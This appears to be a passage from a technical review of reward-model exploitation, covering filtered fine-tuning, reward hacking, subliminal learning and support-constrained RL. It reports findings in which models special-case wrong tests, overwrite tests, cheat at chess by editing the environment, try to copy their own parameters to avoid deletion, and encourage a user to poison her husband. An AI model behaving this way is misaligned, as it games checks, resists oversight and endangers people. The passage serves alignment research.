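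In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, reward-weighted regression came last with both kinds of judge. On 160 prompts, GPT-4 gave these average scores out of 10:

| Training method | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.05 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 |
| Online method (PPO) | 7.02 |

People put filtering above supervised fine-tuning but otherwise agreed with this order, treating the top two as about equal.

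The weights were probably too weak for exploitation of the reward model to explain the poor result. Most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. With weights of $\exp(r/5)$, a response at the top of this range counts only 2.7 times as much as one at the bottom. If the scores followed a bell curve, the weighting would raise the average score of the data by 0.2 standard deviations, while keeping only responses that scored above 0 would raise it by 0.8. Reward-weighted regression was therefore close to plain imitation of the whole pool. Since the pool drew partly on the reward model's training comparisons, which include rejected responses, the poor result may come from copying worse text. Hu and colleagues did not score the trained policies' answers with the reward model, so this explanation is untested.

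Conditional training did better by aiming for a score outside the range of the data. Hu and colleagues asked this model for answers with a score of 5.0. If the scores followed a bell curve, 100,000 responses would most likely contain none that high. The model had to extrapolate from the relation between lower scores and text, and the judges liked its answers. When the researchers asked for −5.0 instead, the model answered a question about time management with a garbled request for a computer program.

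People ranked these answers on richness, clarity and friendliness, not truth. When asked how many text messages are sent worldwide in a minute, the conditional model answered 200 million and cited a report by the International Telecommunication Union. The online model cited another source for a daily total that works out to a quarter of that rate. GPT-4 gave the conditional model's answer 9 out of 10 and praised it for relying on a report. At least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else, so scores from a judge that rewards confident citations without checking them are a poor substitute for true reward. The training here was unweighted, but the same doubt would apply to a weighted policy.

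### Length, repetition and copying

The weighted policies of Baheti and colleagues repeated themselves less than the policy trained with equal weights, but no policy was as varied as the data, which a much larger model had written. The weighted policies also wrote slightly shorter responses than those in the data, and the ones in the table were slightly further from the data in length than the equal-weights policy was. Hu and colleagues give no averages for length or diversity. In one of their examples, the policy trained with reward-weighted regression answered a question about automation and jobs with two words, "Technological progress", so that answer, at least, was not padded to get a higher reward.

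A second task is a better test because its reward had a known shortcut. Baheti and colleagues trained a model with 355 million parameters to reply to Reddit comments. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and unusual words. When trained online, the model learned to score well on some of these with stock replies such as "I'm not sure what you mean." Its reward rose from 2.93 to 3.06, while its two-word diversity fell from 0.409 to 0.024. Training instead on the upvoted comments, weighted by positive advantage, raised the reward to 3.15 and kept diversity at 0.405. This is some of the best evidence from language models that a fixed dataset limits what weighted likelihood training can produce, because both methods used the same reward and only online training led the model to use the shortcut.

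It covers just one shortcut, and people did not judge these replies. The policy trained with the per-token version of A-LoL, which scored highest at 3.28, answered a joke about "bro science" by claiming to be a scientist who could confirm it. None of the five scores measures whether such a claim is true. Reddit comments presumably contain plenty of claims like this, so the policy may not have needed a new combination of features to make one.

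In a third task, models had to reply using a given passage from Wikipedia, and part of the reward came from a classifier that scored whether the reply was faithful to the passage. An obvious way to raise that score is to copy the passage word for word. Plain weighted likelihood, with positive advantage as the weight, again avoided this shortcut. Compared with training on equal weights, it raised the faithfulness score from 0.67 to 0.87, while the measure of copying fell from 5.88 to 5.31. Reward GOLD, which gives more weight to responses that are already likely under the policy, raised faithfulness to 0.79 and copying to 7.30. The total reward for plain weighted likelihood was 2.80, slightly above the 2.76 for human-written replies, but no human check shows whether its replies were better. Models trained without reward weights on a cleaner dataset scored 2.89, so scoring above human writers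 in this task is not evidence that a model exploited the reward.

### A score next to the right answer

Mukherjee and colleagues had something the other experiments lacked, a known correct answer for each question. This covers only part of what makes a conversation good, but it does not depend on GPT-4o's opinion. ReFit is the more relevant of their two methods because its weights are never negative. These are its results when the prompts asked the model to show its reasoning:

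| Dataset | Correct answers, untrained → ReFit | GPT-4o score, untrained → ReFit |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, science exams | 38% → 79% | 6.47 → 7.12 |
| MMLU, many subjects | 28% → 71% | 5.87 → 5.59 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 36% → 65% | 5.99 → 5.84 |
| SciQA, science | 50% → 92% | 7.00 → 7.64 |
| CoSQL, database queries | 20% → 65% | 5.65 → 4.91 |
| MathDial, mathematics tutoring | 0% → 9% | 2.01 → 2.38 |

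Exploiting the score would raise it without producing more correct answers. On CoSQL, accuracy more than tripled while the score that training was supposed to raise clearly fell. The score also fell on MMLU and OpenBookQA, but within the margin of error. The conference version of the paper, *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, reports major gains in the optimized reward, but these are relative to competing training methods.

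The untrained model's accuracy is suspiciously low, barely above guessing among four options on MMLU and zero on MathDial. The model probably often failed to state its answer in the form the grading program expected. Training improved its formatting, raising the share of MMLU responses with the requested reasoning tags from 54% to 98%. Some of the apparent rise in true reward may therefore come from better instruction following, but we can't say how much.

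Comparing the trained policies with each other avoids part of this problem, but the MathDial results are less reassuring. Without the request for reasoning, ReFit had a GPT-4o score of 2.43 and got 6% of the answers right, while a policy trained with direct preference optimization scored 1.85 and got 21% right. With the request, the two trained policies with the highest GPT-4o scores, ReFit and one trained only on the best conversations, had the lowest accuracy. On these hard problems, GPT-4o's scores rewarded something other than correctness, and training on them favored that. Still, ReFit had a higher GPT-4o score and accuracy than the untrained model, and the scores stayed low, so this isn't exploitation as defined earlier.

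### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that plots reward-model score against true reward for weighted fine-tuning of a language model on a fixed dataset, though such plots are common for online training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes the usual measure, the gap between the scores given by the reward model used in training and by a held-out one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) plots both kinds of reward during policy-gradient training, an online method. Training on a proxy reward can at first raise true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but true reward then levels off sooner and may later fall.

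The same plot for weighted likelihood would need four averages. Let $r$ be the reward model's score and $r^*$ the true reward in the same units, and define the gap for a distribution $p$ as

$$G(p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]$$

averaged over prompts. $G(q_w)$ measures how far the reward model overrates the weighted data. $G(\pi_\theta)-G(q_w)$ is what generalization adds. In the small model of flattery and citation, $G(q_w)$ was zero, but the independent policy had a gap of 0.33 with equal weights and 0.55 with reward weights. Its reward-model score was exactly the weighted average of the data, so a comparison of scores alone would have missed the problem.

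An experimenter could use a strong scorer as the true reward and train a smaller reward model to imitate it. The dataset should have several responses to each prompt, so that $q_w$ can be computed separately for each prompt and does not simply favor easy prompts. The main runs would train the policy on this dataset with a range of $\beta$ values, including equal weights as a baseline, and save checkpoints without using the reward model to choose among them. Sampling both at full temperature and with truncation would show whether decoding hides any drift.

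Testing a range of $\beta$ matters because a single comparison before and after training can mislead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small exact example in which the proxy overrates two rare, bad outputs. Optimizing the proxy at first raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but stronger optimization lowers it to 0.40. Comparing only the start and the end would show an improvement and miss the later decline. When the proxy overrates an output that is already common, true reward falls from the beginning. A fixed dataset would probably contain many copies of such an output and so offer no protection against this error.

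The experiment also needs an online run against the same reward model. Without it, a lack of exploitation under weighted training might only mean that the reward model was too good to exploit. The online run should take little compute. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), online training took no more than 200 steps to over-optimize a reward model that predicted only a numerical score.

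An experimenter could remove from the dataset every response that both flatters the user and cites a source, then add a bonus for that combination to the reward model. The bonus would not change any training weight, because no remaining response would have both features. The policy would be exploiting the reward model outside the dataset if human judges disliked the combination and the policy produced it more often, relative to a baseline trained on the same responses with equal weights, as responses with either feature were weighted more heavily.

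## Fine-tuning on filtered data: two experiments in which the excluded behavior appeared

Filtering, the form of weighted likelihood in which every weight is 1 or 0, makes the support argument easier to test. Researchers can remove one recognizable behavior from a dataset, train on the rest, and count how often the trained model produces it. In two experiments from 2025, the excluded behavior did appear. The filters in both were language models prompted to look for a particular fault, not learned reward models, and they were mostly right as far as anyone checked. The experiments therefore test whether training on some responses can encourage behavior that the filter excluded, but not whether training would spread a reward model's errors.

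### Honest solutions to problems with a wrong test

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) used short programming problems, each with a set of test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three integers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test. To pass it, a program needs extra code that recognizes the tested input and returns the wrong number. Azarbal and colleagues counted any program special-cased in this way as a hack.

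The researchers collected responses from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, using a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that told it to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. A language model acting as judge classified 28% of the responses as hacks. For each problem, the researchers drew ten responses and kept one at random from those the judge considered honest. If all ten were hacks, they dropped the problem. This left 146 responses, each with some written reasoning followed by an honest program.

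They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these responses in two ways. For the control, they kept the encouraging system prompt in the training data. For the other version, they removed it, so the model learned to give the same responses to the problem alone. They tested both models on new problems of the same kind, with and without the encouraging prompt.

The control's hack rate fell, as expected for a model trained on its own honest work. The model trained with the prompt removed hacked significantly more often than before training, although its dataset contained no hacks. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the prompt kept. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because a model trained on hacks that appear only after a request for them may mainly learn to follow instructions. Training on hacks with the prompt removed produced the most hacking.

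Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the honest responses from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o hacked more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more after training with the prompt removed than with it kept.

### How honest answers could teach hacking

Write $s$ for the encouraging prompt, $x$ for the problem and $\pi_0$ for the model before training. Both versions have the same target:

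$$q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid s,x)\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is not a hack}]$$

The control fits $\pi_\theta(y\mid s,x)$ to this target, and the other version fits $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. In either case, a model that fit the target exactly would never hack on a training problem. The test problems were new but came from the same distribution as the training problems, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the rise.

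Azarbal and colleagues think the reasoning explains this result. The filter judged only the final program, and the prompt still influenced the reasoning before it. Half of the reasoning traces mention the test cases, 32% include a stated intention to pass them, and 20% include a remark that one is wrong. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three integers, and a test expected 10 when the right answer was 30. The model wrote that it would return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote an ordinary maximum function. The program was honest and was correctly judged so, but training on this response also teaches the model to plan a hack. Such cases were a minority. In a random sample of ten responses, the researchers labeled two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

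A rough calculation shows how this could raise the hack rate in one model and lower it in another. Suppose that hacks occur only after reasoning that aims to pass the tests. A model's hack rate is then the share of its responses with such reasoning multiplied by the chance of a hack after it. If 28% of the original responses were hacks and 32% of the remaining ones had this kind of reasoning, then about 51% of the original responses had it, and about 55% of those ended in a hack. Now suppose that training brings the share of test-focused reasoning to the 32% found in the data and lowers the chance of a hack after it from 55% to 38%. (The 38% and the starting shares of 10% and 80% below are invented.)

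| Model and training | Test-focused reasoning | Hack after such reasoning | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt kept | 51% → 32% | 55% → 38% | 28% → 12% |
| Prompt removed, model seldom thinks about tests | 10% → 32% | 55% → 38% | 5.5% → 12% |
| Prompt removed, model often thinks about tests | 80% → 32% | 55% → 38% | 44% → 12% |

With these numbers, removing the prompt raises the hack rate of any model that starts with less than 22% test-focused reasoning and lowers it for the rest. This fits the rise in GPT-4o and the fall in the two GPT-4.1 models.

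It does not yet explain why the GPT-4.1 models still hacked more than their controls. The log-linear model offers a possible reason, since its gradient depends on the gap between the data and the policy's own responses. With the prompt kept, 28% of GPT-4o-mini's responses are hacks at the start and none of the data are, so the gradient pushes strongly against hacking. In the second row of the table, the data contain only 5.5 percentage points fewer hacks than the model's own responses, but 22 points more test-focused reasoning. So the same responses can teach a model mostly to resist a request for hacks or mostly to think about the tests, depending on how it would already have responded in the training context.

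The model has to combine test-focused reasoning with a hacked program, which never occurred together in the training data, much as the small model combined flattery and citation. But here the data contain evidence against the combination, because every response with test-focused reasoning ends in an honest program. Training longer on more data would presumably teach the model this pattern, which might shrink or reverse the effect.

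### Reasons for doubt

The experiment used only 146 training responses and one kind of programming problem, along with a multiple-choice variant of it. Azarbal and colleagues don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack today. Few developers would accidentally follow their procedure of encouraging a behavior, filtering it out and then hiding the encouragement.

The judge could also have missed some hacks. The researchers read many of the responses and searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test". They found two or three hacks that the judge had missed and removed them. If two more remained, they would make up 1.4% of the dataset. The effect also appeared in the multiple-choice variant, which is reassuring because the model there chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so the labels did not depend on a judge.

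A subtler objection is that the filter may remove the problems that are easy to hack. The dataset would then consist largely of responses that talk about passing the tests but solve the problem honestly, which may be as close to a hack as the model gets on problems where special-casing is awkward. Drawing ten responses per problem reduces this bias. If the model hacks a problem 90% of the time, the problem has a 10% chance of staying in the dataset with one draw and a 65% chance with ten.

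The experiment lacks a run that trains on the programs without the reasoning, and Azarbal and colleagues agree that one would be valuable. If the hack rate still rose in such a run, the explanation based on reasoning would be wrong or at least incomplete.

GPT-4o-mini could already hack before training, which matters most for the support argument. Hacks were outside the sample support, and a perfect filter would also put them outside the source support, since the source here is the model and the filter together. But they were well inside the model's effective support before training, when it hacked in more than a quarter of its responses if encouraged to. Training made an existing behavior more likely in a context where it had been less common, rather than creating a new one. This still refutes the idea that giving a response zero weight keeps it from becoming more probable.

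### Subliminal learning as a rival explanation

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a behavior can transfer through data that has no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) summarize the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model receives a prompt saying that it loves cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes any response that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. A "student" model trains on the remaining sequences without the teacher's prompt. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes names the cat. Azarbal and colleagues followed the same procedure with programs instead of numbers, so perhaps the honest programs carried a tendency to hack that had nothing to do with the reasoning people can read.

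Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Under suitable conditions, a gradient step toward the teacher's outputs then also moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. They found no transfer between models that started from different parameters. Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. In all of them, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so they concluded that the increase was not purely subliminal. They add that a subliminal part may explain why it was largest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

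Later work weakens this argument. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a preference for an animal can pass between models that differ in starting parameters, training text, size or architecture, though the transfer is much weaker than between identical models. In their experiments with 160-million-parameter Pythia models, 97% of students trained on numbers from an identical model named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student. The median rise among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in starting parameters and in the order of their training text, 19% of students beat every control, and the median rise among them was 0.8 points. The test with other models therefore still counts against a purely subliminal explanation, but it can't rule one out.

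In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added ones. It also usually faded when the system prompt at test time differed from the one used in training. One student named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers under the training prompt but at most 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. Azarbal and colleagues worked with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service changes the parameters.

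How often each number occurs seems to be an important part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but did not depend on the prompt or on each other. Training on these kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in the Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in four larger models of another family. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that in two filtered datasets, about 70% of the measurable difference between biased and neutral prompts came from five tokens per response. So subliminal learning also works through features that the training data and the new behavior share inside the network, even if a person wouldn't recognize them. Which explanation is right makes little difference to the support argument, because the excluded behavior becomes more likely either way. It matters much more to a developer, because filtering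 out suspicious reasoning would help only if the reasoning is the cause.

### Changing the prompt in the other direction

Azarbal and colleagues later reversed their procedure to make it useful and called the result recontextualization. As *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes it, the model generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior and is then trained on them under prompts that permit it. The careful behavior should carry over to situations where nobody asked for it. Azarbal and colleagues apply the method during online reinforcement learning, so their results aren't direct evidence about training on a fixed dataset.

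Inoculation prompting is a related method that keeps the responses unchanged and adds a request for the bad behavior to the training prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches a theory of why this helps, in which the best instruction makes the starting model show as much of the unwanted trait and as little of the wanted one as possible. The model then has little left to learn about the unwanted trait from training. This deliberately applies the earlier reasoning about gaps between the data and the policy.

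Neither approach removes a behavior reliably. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, inoculation gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. These models gave almost no misaligned answers (answers that express harmful aims or values) to ordinary test questions, but the average rate rose to 7.1% when the questions came with the educational prompt from training. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions. The pattern was not clear in GPT-4o. A test with only one kind of prompt could therefore miss behavior that a model learned from its training data.

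### Harmless exploits as training data

The responses that Azarbal and colleagues trained on came close to the excluded behavior, since some openly discussed it. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) looked for behavior further from the training data. They built a dataset of 1,073 short conversations in which a user sets a task and explains how the answer will be graded. For example, the user might ask for a readable summary and say that the grade depends on short sentences, or ask for a function and say that it only needs to pass a few tests. The assistant gives a poor answer that scores well by the stated measure. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, and a judge based on the same model removed those with harmful or dishonest content, such as lies or dangerous advice. This filtering gave the remaining hacks a weight of 1 and harmful answers a weight of 0.

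The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. The controls were the same models before fine-tuning and models fine-tuned on a second dataset without hacks. To account for random variation between runs, they repeated the fine-tuning ten times on the hacks and six times on the control data.

The hacking spread to new kinds of tasks. The trained models scored above both controls on all but two of the tests of reward seeking. Some tests resembled the training data, and others required a different kind of action, such as choosing the grader least likely to notice a bad answer or writing a reward function that always returns the maximum. The test least like the training data was a game of chess played through a computer's command line. To cheat, a model has to read the chess program's code, find a weakness and change the environment over several steps so that it appears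 to have won. The trained model attempted this in 94% of games, and at a high rate even when nobody had suggested hacking.

When the prompt explicitly asked for a hack, the model's success rate fell from 27% before training to 8% after. Models trained on the control data had similar trouble, so Taylor and colleagues attribute the drop to the format of the data, in which every conversation ends after one answer. The dataset therefore limited what the model could do. Training on it made attempts to cheat far more common but did not teach the model how to carry them out, and may have weakened the skills it already had.

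The excluded category also appeared. GPT-4.1 models trained on the harmless hacks sometimes fantasized about dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, or tried to copy their own parameters to avoid deletion. GPT-4o scored the alignment of each answer from 0 to 100, and answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers were generally less common than in models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but attempts to avoid deletion were more common in some cases. The researchers picked out the most shocking examples, so these show what the models can produce, not what they usually produce.

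Variety in the data seems to matter here, as it did in the experiments on combining skills. Training on the coding tasks alone did not lead to broad misalignment, but training on the full range of tasks did, even when the researchers heavily diluted the hacks with ordinary conversations. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that only 100 of the 1,073 tasks involve coding. If the coding runs used only those 100, they also had far less data, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

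The theorem about weighted likelihood doesn't cover prompts outside the dataset, such as the questions about ruling the world, so these results don't contradict it. This experiment's test prompts are much further from its training prompts than those in the experiment on wrong tests, and it provides less evidence about what happens on familiar prompts. The judge may also have missed some harmful content, and the model could presumably have written harmful answers before training if prompted in the right way.

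The results depend heavily on the model. All four models that Taylor and colleagues trained learned to hack in new settings, but they emphasize unrelated misalignment in GPT-4.1, the strongest of the four. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained on hacks that did minor harm, their rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The effect was weaker in GPT-4.1-mini than in GPT-4.1. All of the tasks in that paper are synthetic and similar in structure, so the training and test tasks differ less than the terms "minor" and "serious" suggest.

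Factors other than size also matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, some of which the researchers held out of training. After fine-tuning on the other types, models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used the held-out exploits significantly more often. Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. The Qwen result roughly fits the support argument, while the GPT-OSS result fits the reply. The difference must come from the models themselves, such as from what they learned before fine-tuning.

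Training data can encourage reward hacking without containing examples of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Anthropic researchers Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) generated one set of documents describing a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, always exploits its reward when it can, and a second set in which it never does. Training on the first set raised the hack rate from 4.7% to 9.1% in their largest test model and from 4.1% to 7.2% in a smaller one, Haiku. The second set lowered the rates to 3.5% and 2.9%. In one of the other models, the first set did not increase hacking. After a light form of further training, the Haiku model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for the control. More realistic further training eliminated nearly all of the worst behavior and left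 only small effects on milder kinds. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they used around 150 million tokens of text about hacking, far more than a model would normally see at once. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), however, about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values did not prevent misalignment when the model then learned to hack.

### When the filter lets hacks through

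In all these experiments, any filter was meant to remove the bad behavior. A faulty reward model would instead keep some of it and give it a high weight. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a filter with this fault. Their task is a number game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both, so it can pass by solving the problem or by rewriting the test. The researchers collected about 16,000 responses from a stronger model, o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of those, o4-mini had cheated.

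After five passes over this data, the trained models almost never hacked. Fine-tuning on a few overrated responses therefore did not by itself lead to much hacking, which supports the claim that a fixed dataset restrains the model. This result also makes it less likely that a hack or two missed by the judge explains the results of Azarbal and colleagues, although the models and tasks were different.

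The few hacks mattered once online reinforcement learning began, with passing the test as the main reward. Two of the larger models soon cheated in 80% to 90% of their responses, and one reached 96% in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hardly cheated. Without the fine-tuning, six of eight models never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. In a further test, the researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 responses and varied the share of hacks. Models that had seen 10% or 20% hacks began cheating earlier during online training than those that had seen 5%.

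The fine-tuning data may have taught a particular method of cheating too. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning almost always rewrote the test so that it would pass. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with only reinforcement learning left the test alone and changed the target number to one it could reach. The models differ in size, so the fine-tuning data may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

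## Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization: where a reward model's errors lie

A policy can exploit a reward model outside the policy's training dataset only if training makes new responses more likely and the reward model overrates them. The experiments on filtered data address only the first condition. The argument for the second usually assumes that reward models score responses well when they resemble the reward model's own training data and badly when they don't. That data may differ from the dataset used to train the policy.

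Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this premise and built a training method on it, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). Their experiments show which responses a reward model scores wrongly. They don't measure how far weighted likelihood moves a model from its data, because BSPO is an online method in which the reward model scores new responses throughout training.

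### Support measured token by token

Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing its next-token output layer with one that produces a score. Dai and colleagues kept both layers. They trained the network to score responses and, with a weight of 0.01, to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. The network gives the next token $v$ a probability $\beta(v\mid s)$, where $s$ is the prompt with the tokens so far. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the constant in the exponential weights.) In the theory, a token is supported if its probability is above zero, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so the program uses a threshold of 0.0001.

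BSPO changes the value function, which estimates the eventual score of a response from its beginning:

$$Q(s,v)=\begin{cases} r(s,v)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{v'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',v')\big] & \text{if } v \text{ is supported}\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is $s$ followed by $v$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The reward $r$ is zero until the last token, when the reward model scores the whole response. An unsupported token gets the floor value $Q_{\min}$ no matter how highly the reward model would score the finished response, so the policy learns to avoid it. Supported tokens keep their ordinary values if the policy uses only supported tokens afterward. Dai and colleagues prove that an exact version of the method keeps improving the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

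As with truncated decoding, the threshold applies to each token instead of the whole response, so a very large set of responses counts as supported. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.001, is supported even though its total probability is $10^{-600}$. The combination of flattery and citation would pass if the network assigns a citation after flattery a probability above 1 in 10,000. BSPO therefore rules out strange text but allows most new combinations of ordinary text.

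### Reward-model errors inside and outside the support

People can't grade every response during a training run, so Dai and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters in their place and treated its scores as the true reward. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced this design. The gold model labeled 30,000 pairs of responses, and Dai and colleagues used these to train smaller proxy models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained the policy on the proxy's scores.

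The researchers paired each response from three runs of ordinary online training with the starting model's response to the same prompt, then checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The two agreed on 75.9%, 71.6% and 74.8% of pairs for supported responses in the three runs, about as often as on the proxy's test set. For unsupported responses, they agreed on 58.1%, 62.3% and 59.0%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

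Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, and the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply when the gold score began to fall. BSPO kept that number low, and its gold score kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than that of any of the five comparison methods. One of the five used a KL penalty, and its gold score began to fall when the policy was closer to the starting model than BSPO's policy got without a decline. Results were similar when GPT-4o replaced the gold model as the judge. Ordinary training won 51% of comparisons with the starting model halfway through and 47% at the end, while BSPO won 58% and then 62%.

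Unfamiliar text probably does not explain all of the difference in accuracy. Late in training, the policy has learned to write whatever the proxy scores highly, which favors responses that the proxy overrates. Late responses are also more often unsupported, so the comparison does not separate the two causes. Longer responses are more likely to be unsupported because a single unsupported token puts the whole response outside the support. If each token had a 0.2% chance of being unsupported, 18% of 100-token responses would be outside, compared with 45% of 300-token responses. Ordinary training pushed responses toward the maximum length. The success of BSPO is better evidence of the effect of unsupported tokens, because the researchers changed how often those tokens appeared and the decline in gold score went away.

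A case in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a reward model's errors. The paper studies best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. One wrong answer to a mathematics problem scored higher than 99.8% of all responses. A second model, trained to recognize familiar responses, correctly flagged the answer as unusual, but probably because of its formatting. The reward model seems to have overrated the answer's long, step-by-step explanation, which is a common feature of good answers.

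A reward can also stay accurate while the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model judge provided the reward for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 responses, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of correct answers, so the judge never overestimated correctness on average. The run was short and the policy small, but it shows that a reward model doesn't necessarily overrate new responses.

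### Why more of the same data would not help

Even a large training set may not make a reward model reliable for all responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why. Its argument assumes that the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in its data. Once the policy writes different responses, another approximation would be better.

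Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can learn only one rule about length. If every training response has fewer than 200 words, the reward model learns that longer is better and ranks every training pair correctly. When the policy starts writing answers of 300 and 400 words, the reward model wrongly ranks the longer ones higher. Training it on more answers under 200 words wouldn't correct this, because the rule is right for all of them.

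Let $L_1(\theta)$ be the reward model's average loss on responses from the starting policy, and $L_i(\theta)$ its average loss on responses from the policy at a later step $i$. With unlimited data from the starting policy, training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimize $L_1$, but the best parameters for scoring responses at step $i$ are the $\theta^*$ that minimize $L_i$. By definition $L_i(\theta^\circ)\ge L_i(\theta^*)$, and the gap need not shrink as we add data from the starting policy, so training on that data can give a statistically inconsistent estimate of $\theta^*$.

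The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose is to retrain the reward model on its old data, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. The exact weight is

$$\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the retrained version beat the reference summaries in 73.6% of comparisons, against 62.9% for ordinary online training.

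This doesn't prove that the reward model's inconsistency caused the whole shortfall. The exact weights vary so much that the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. With that change, a pair a thousand times less probable under the new policy counts only 0.7% less. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty at each stage. In a separate comparison with one run per method, the win rate was 59.6% for ordinary training, 67.5% for moving the reference point alone, and 71.7% for the full method. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any correction to the reward model.

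With fixed weights, changes in the policy can't cause this shift. But if the responses come from a different source than the reward model's training data, the distribution has shifted before policy training begins.

### Errors on familiar responses

The proxies that Dai and colleagues tested still misranked about a quarter of the supported pairs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a policy exploited an error on familiar text during online training. The reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, which a preference dataset very likely contains, and the policy kept apologizing until training collapsed.

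Even a reward model with no such bias makes errors by chance. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) study methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons and distinguish two kinds of reward hacking caused by rare responses. In Type I, a poor response happens to win its few comparisons, and the policy learns to favor it. In Type II, a good response happens to lose, and the policy moves away from something the starting model did well.

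The proof of Type I uses three possible responses. The first two have a true reward of 1 and the third has 0. The starting model is already good, giving the first two responses a probability of 42% each and the third 16%. Each of the $N$ comparisons has a $1/N$ chance of matching the third response against the first, and otherwise matches the first against the second. The chance that the third response appears exactly once is at least $1/e$, or 37%. Under the standard model of human choice, in which the chance of preferring a response is a logistic function of the difference in reward, the worse response wins that comparison with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 27%. Both happen at least 9.9% of the time, however large the dataset.

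When they do, the third response wins the only comparison DPO has for it. DPO then raises that response's probability as far as the model allows, which in this example makes all three responses equally likely. The average true reward falls from 0.845 to 0.667. All three responses are in the data, and the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.1 nats, so a policy can lose a good deal of true reward while staying close to the starting model.

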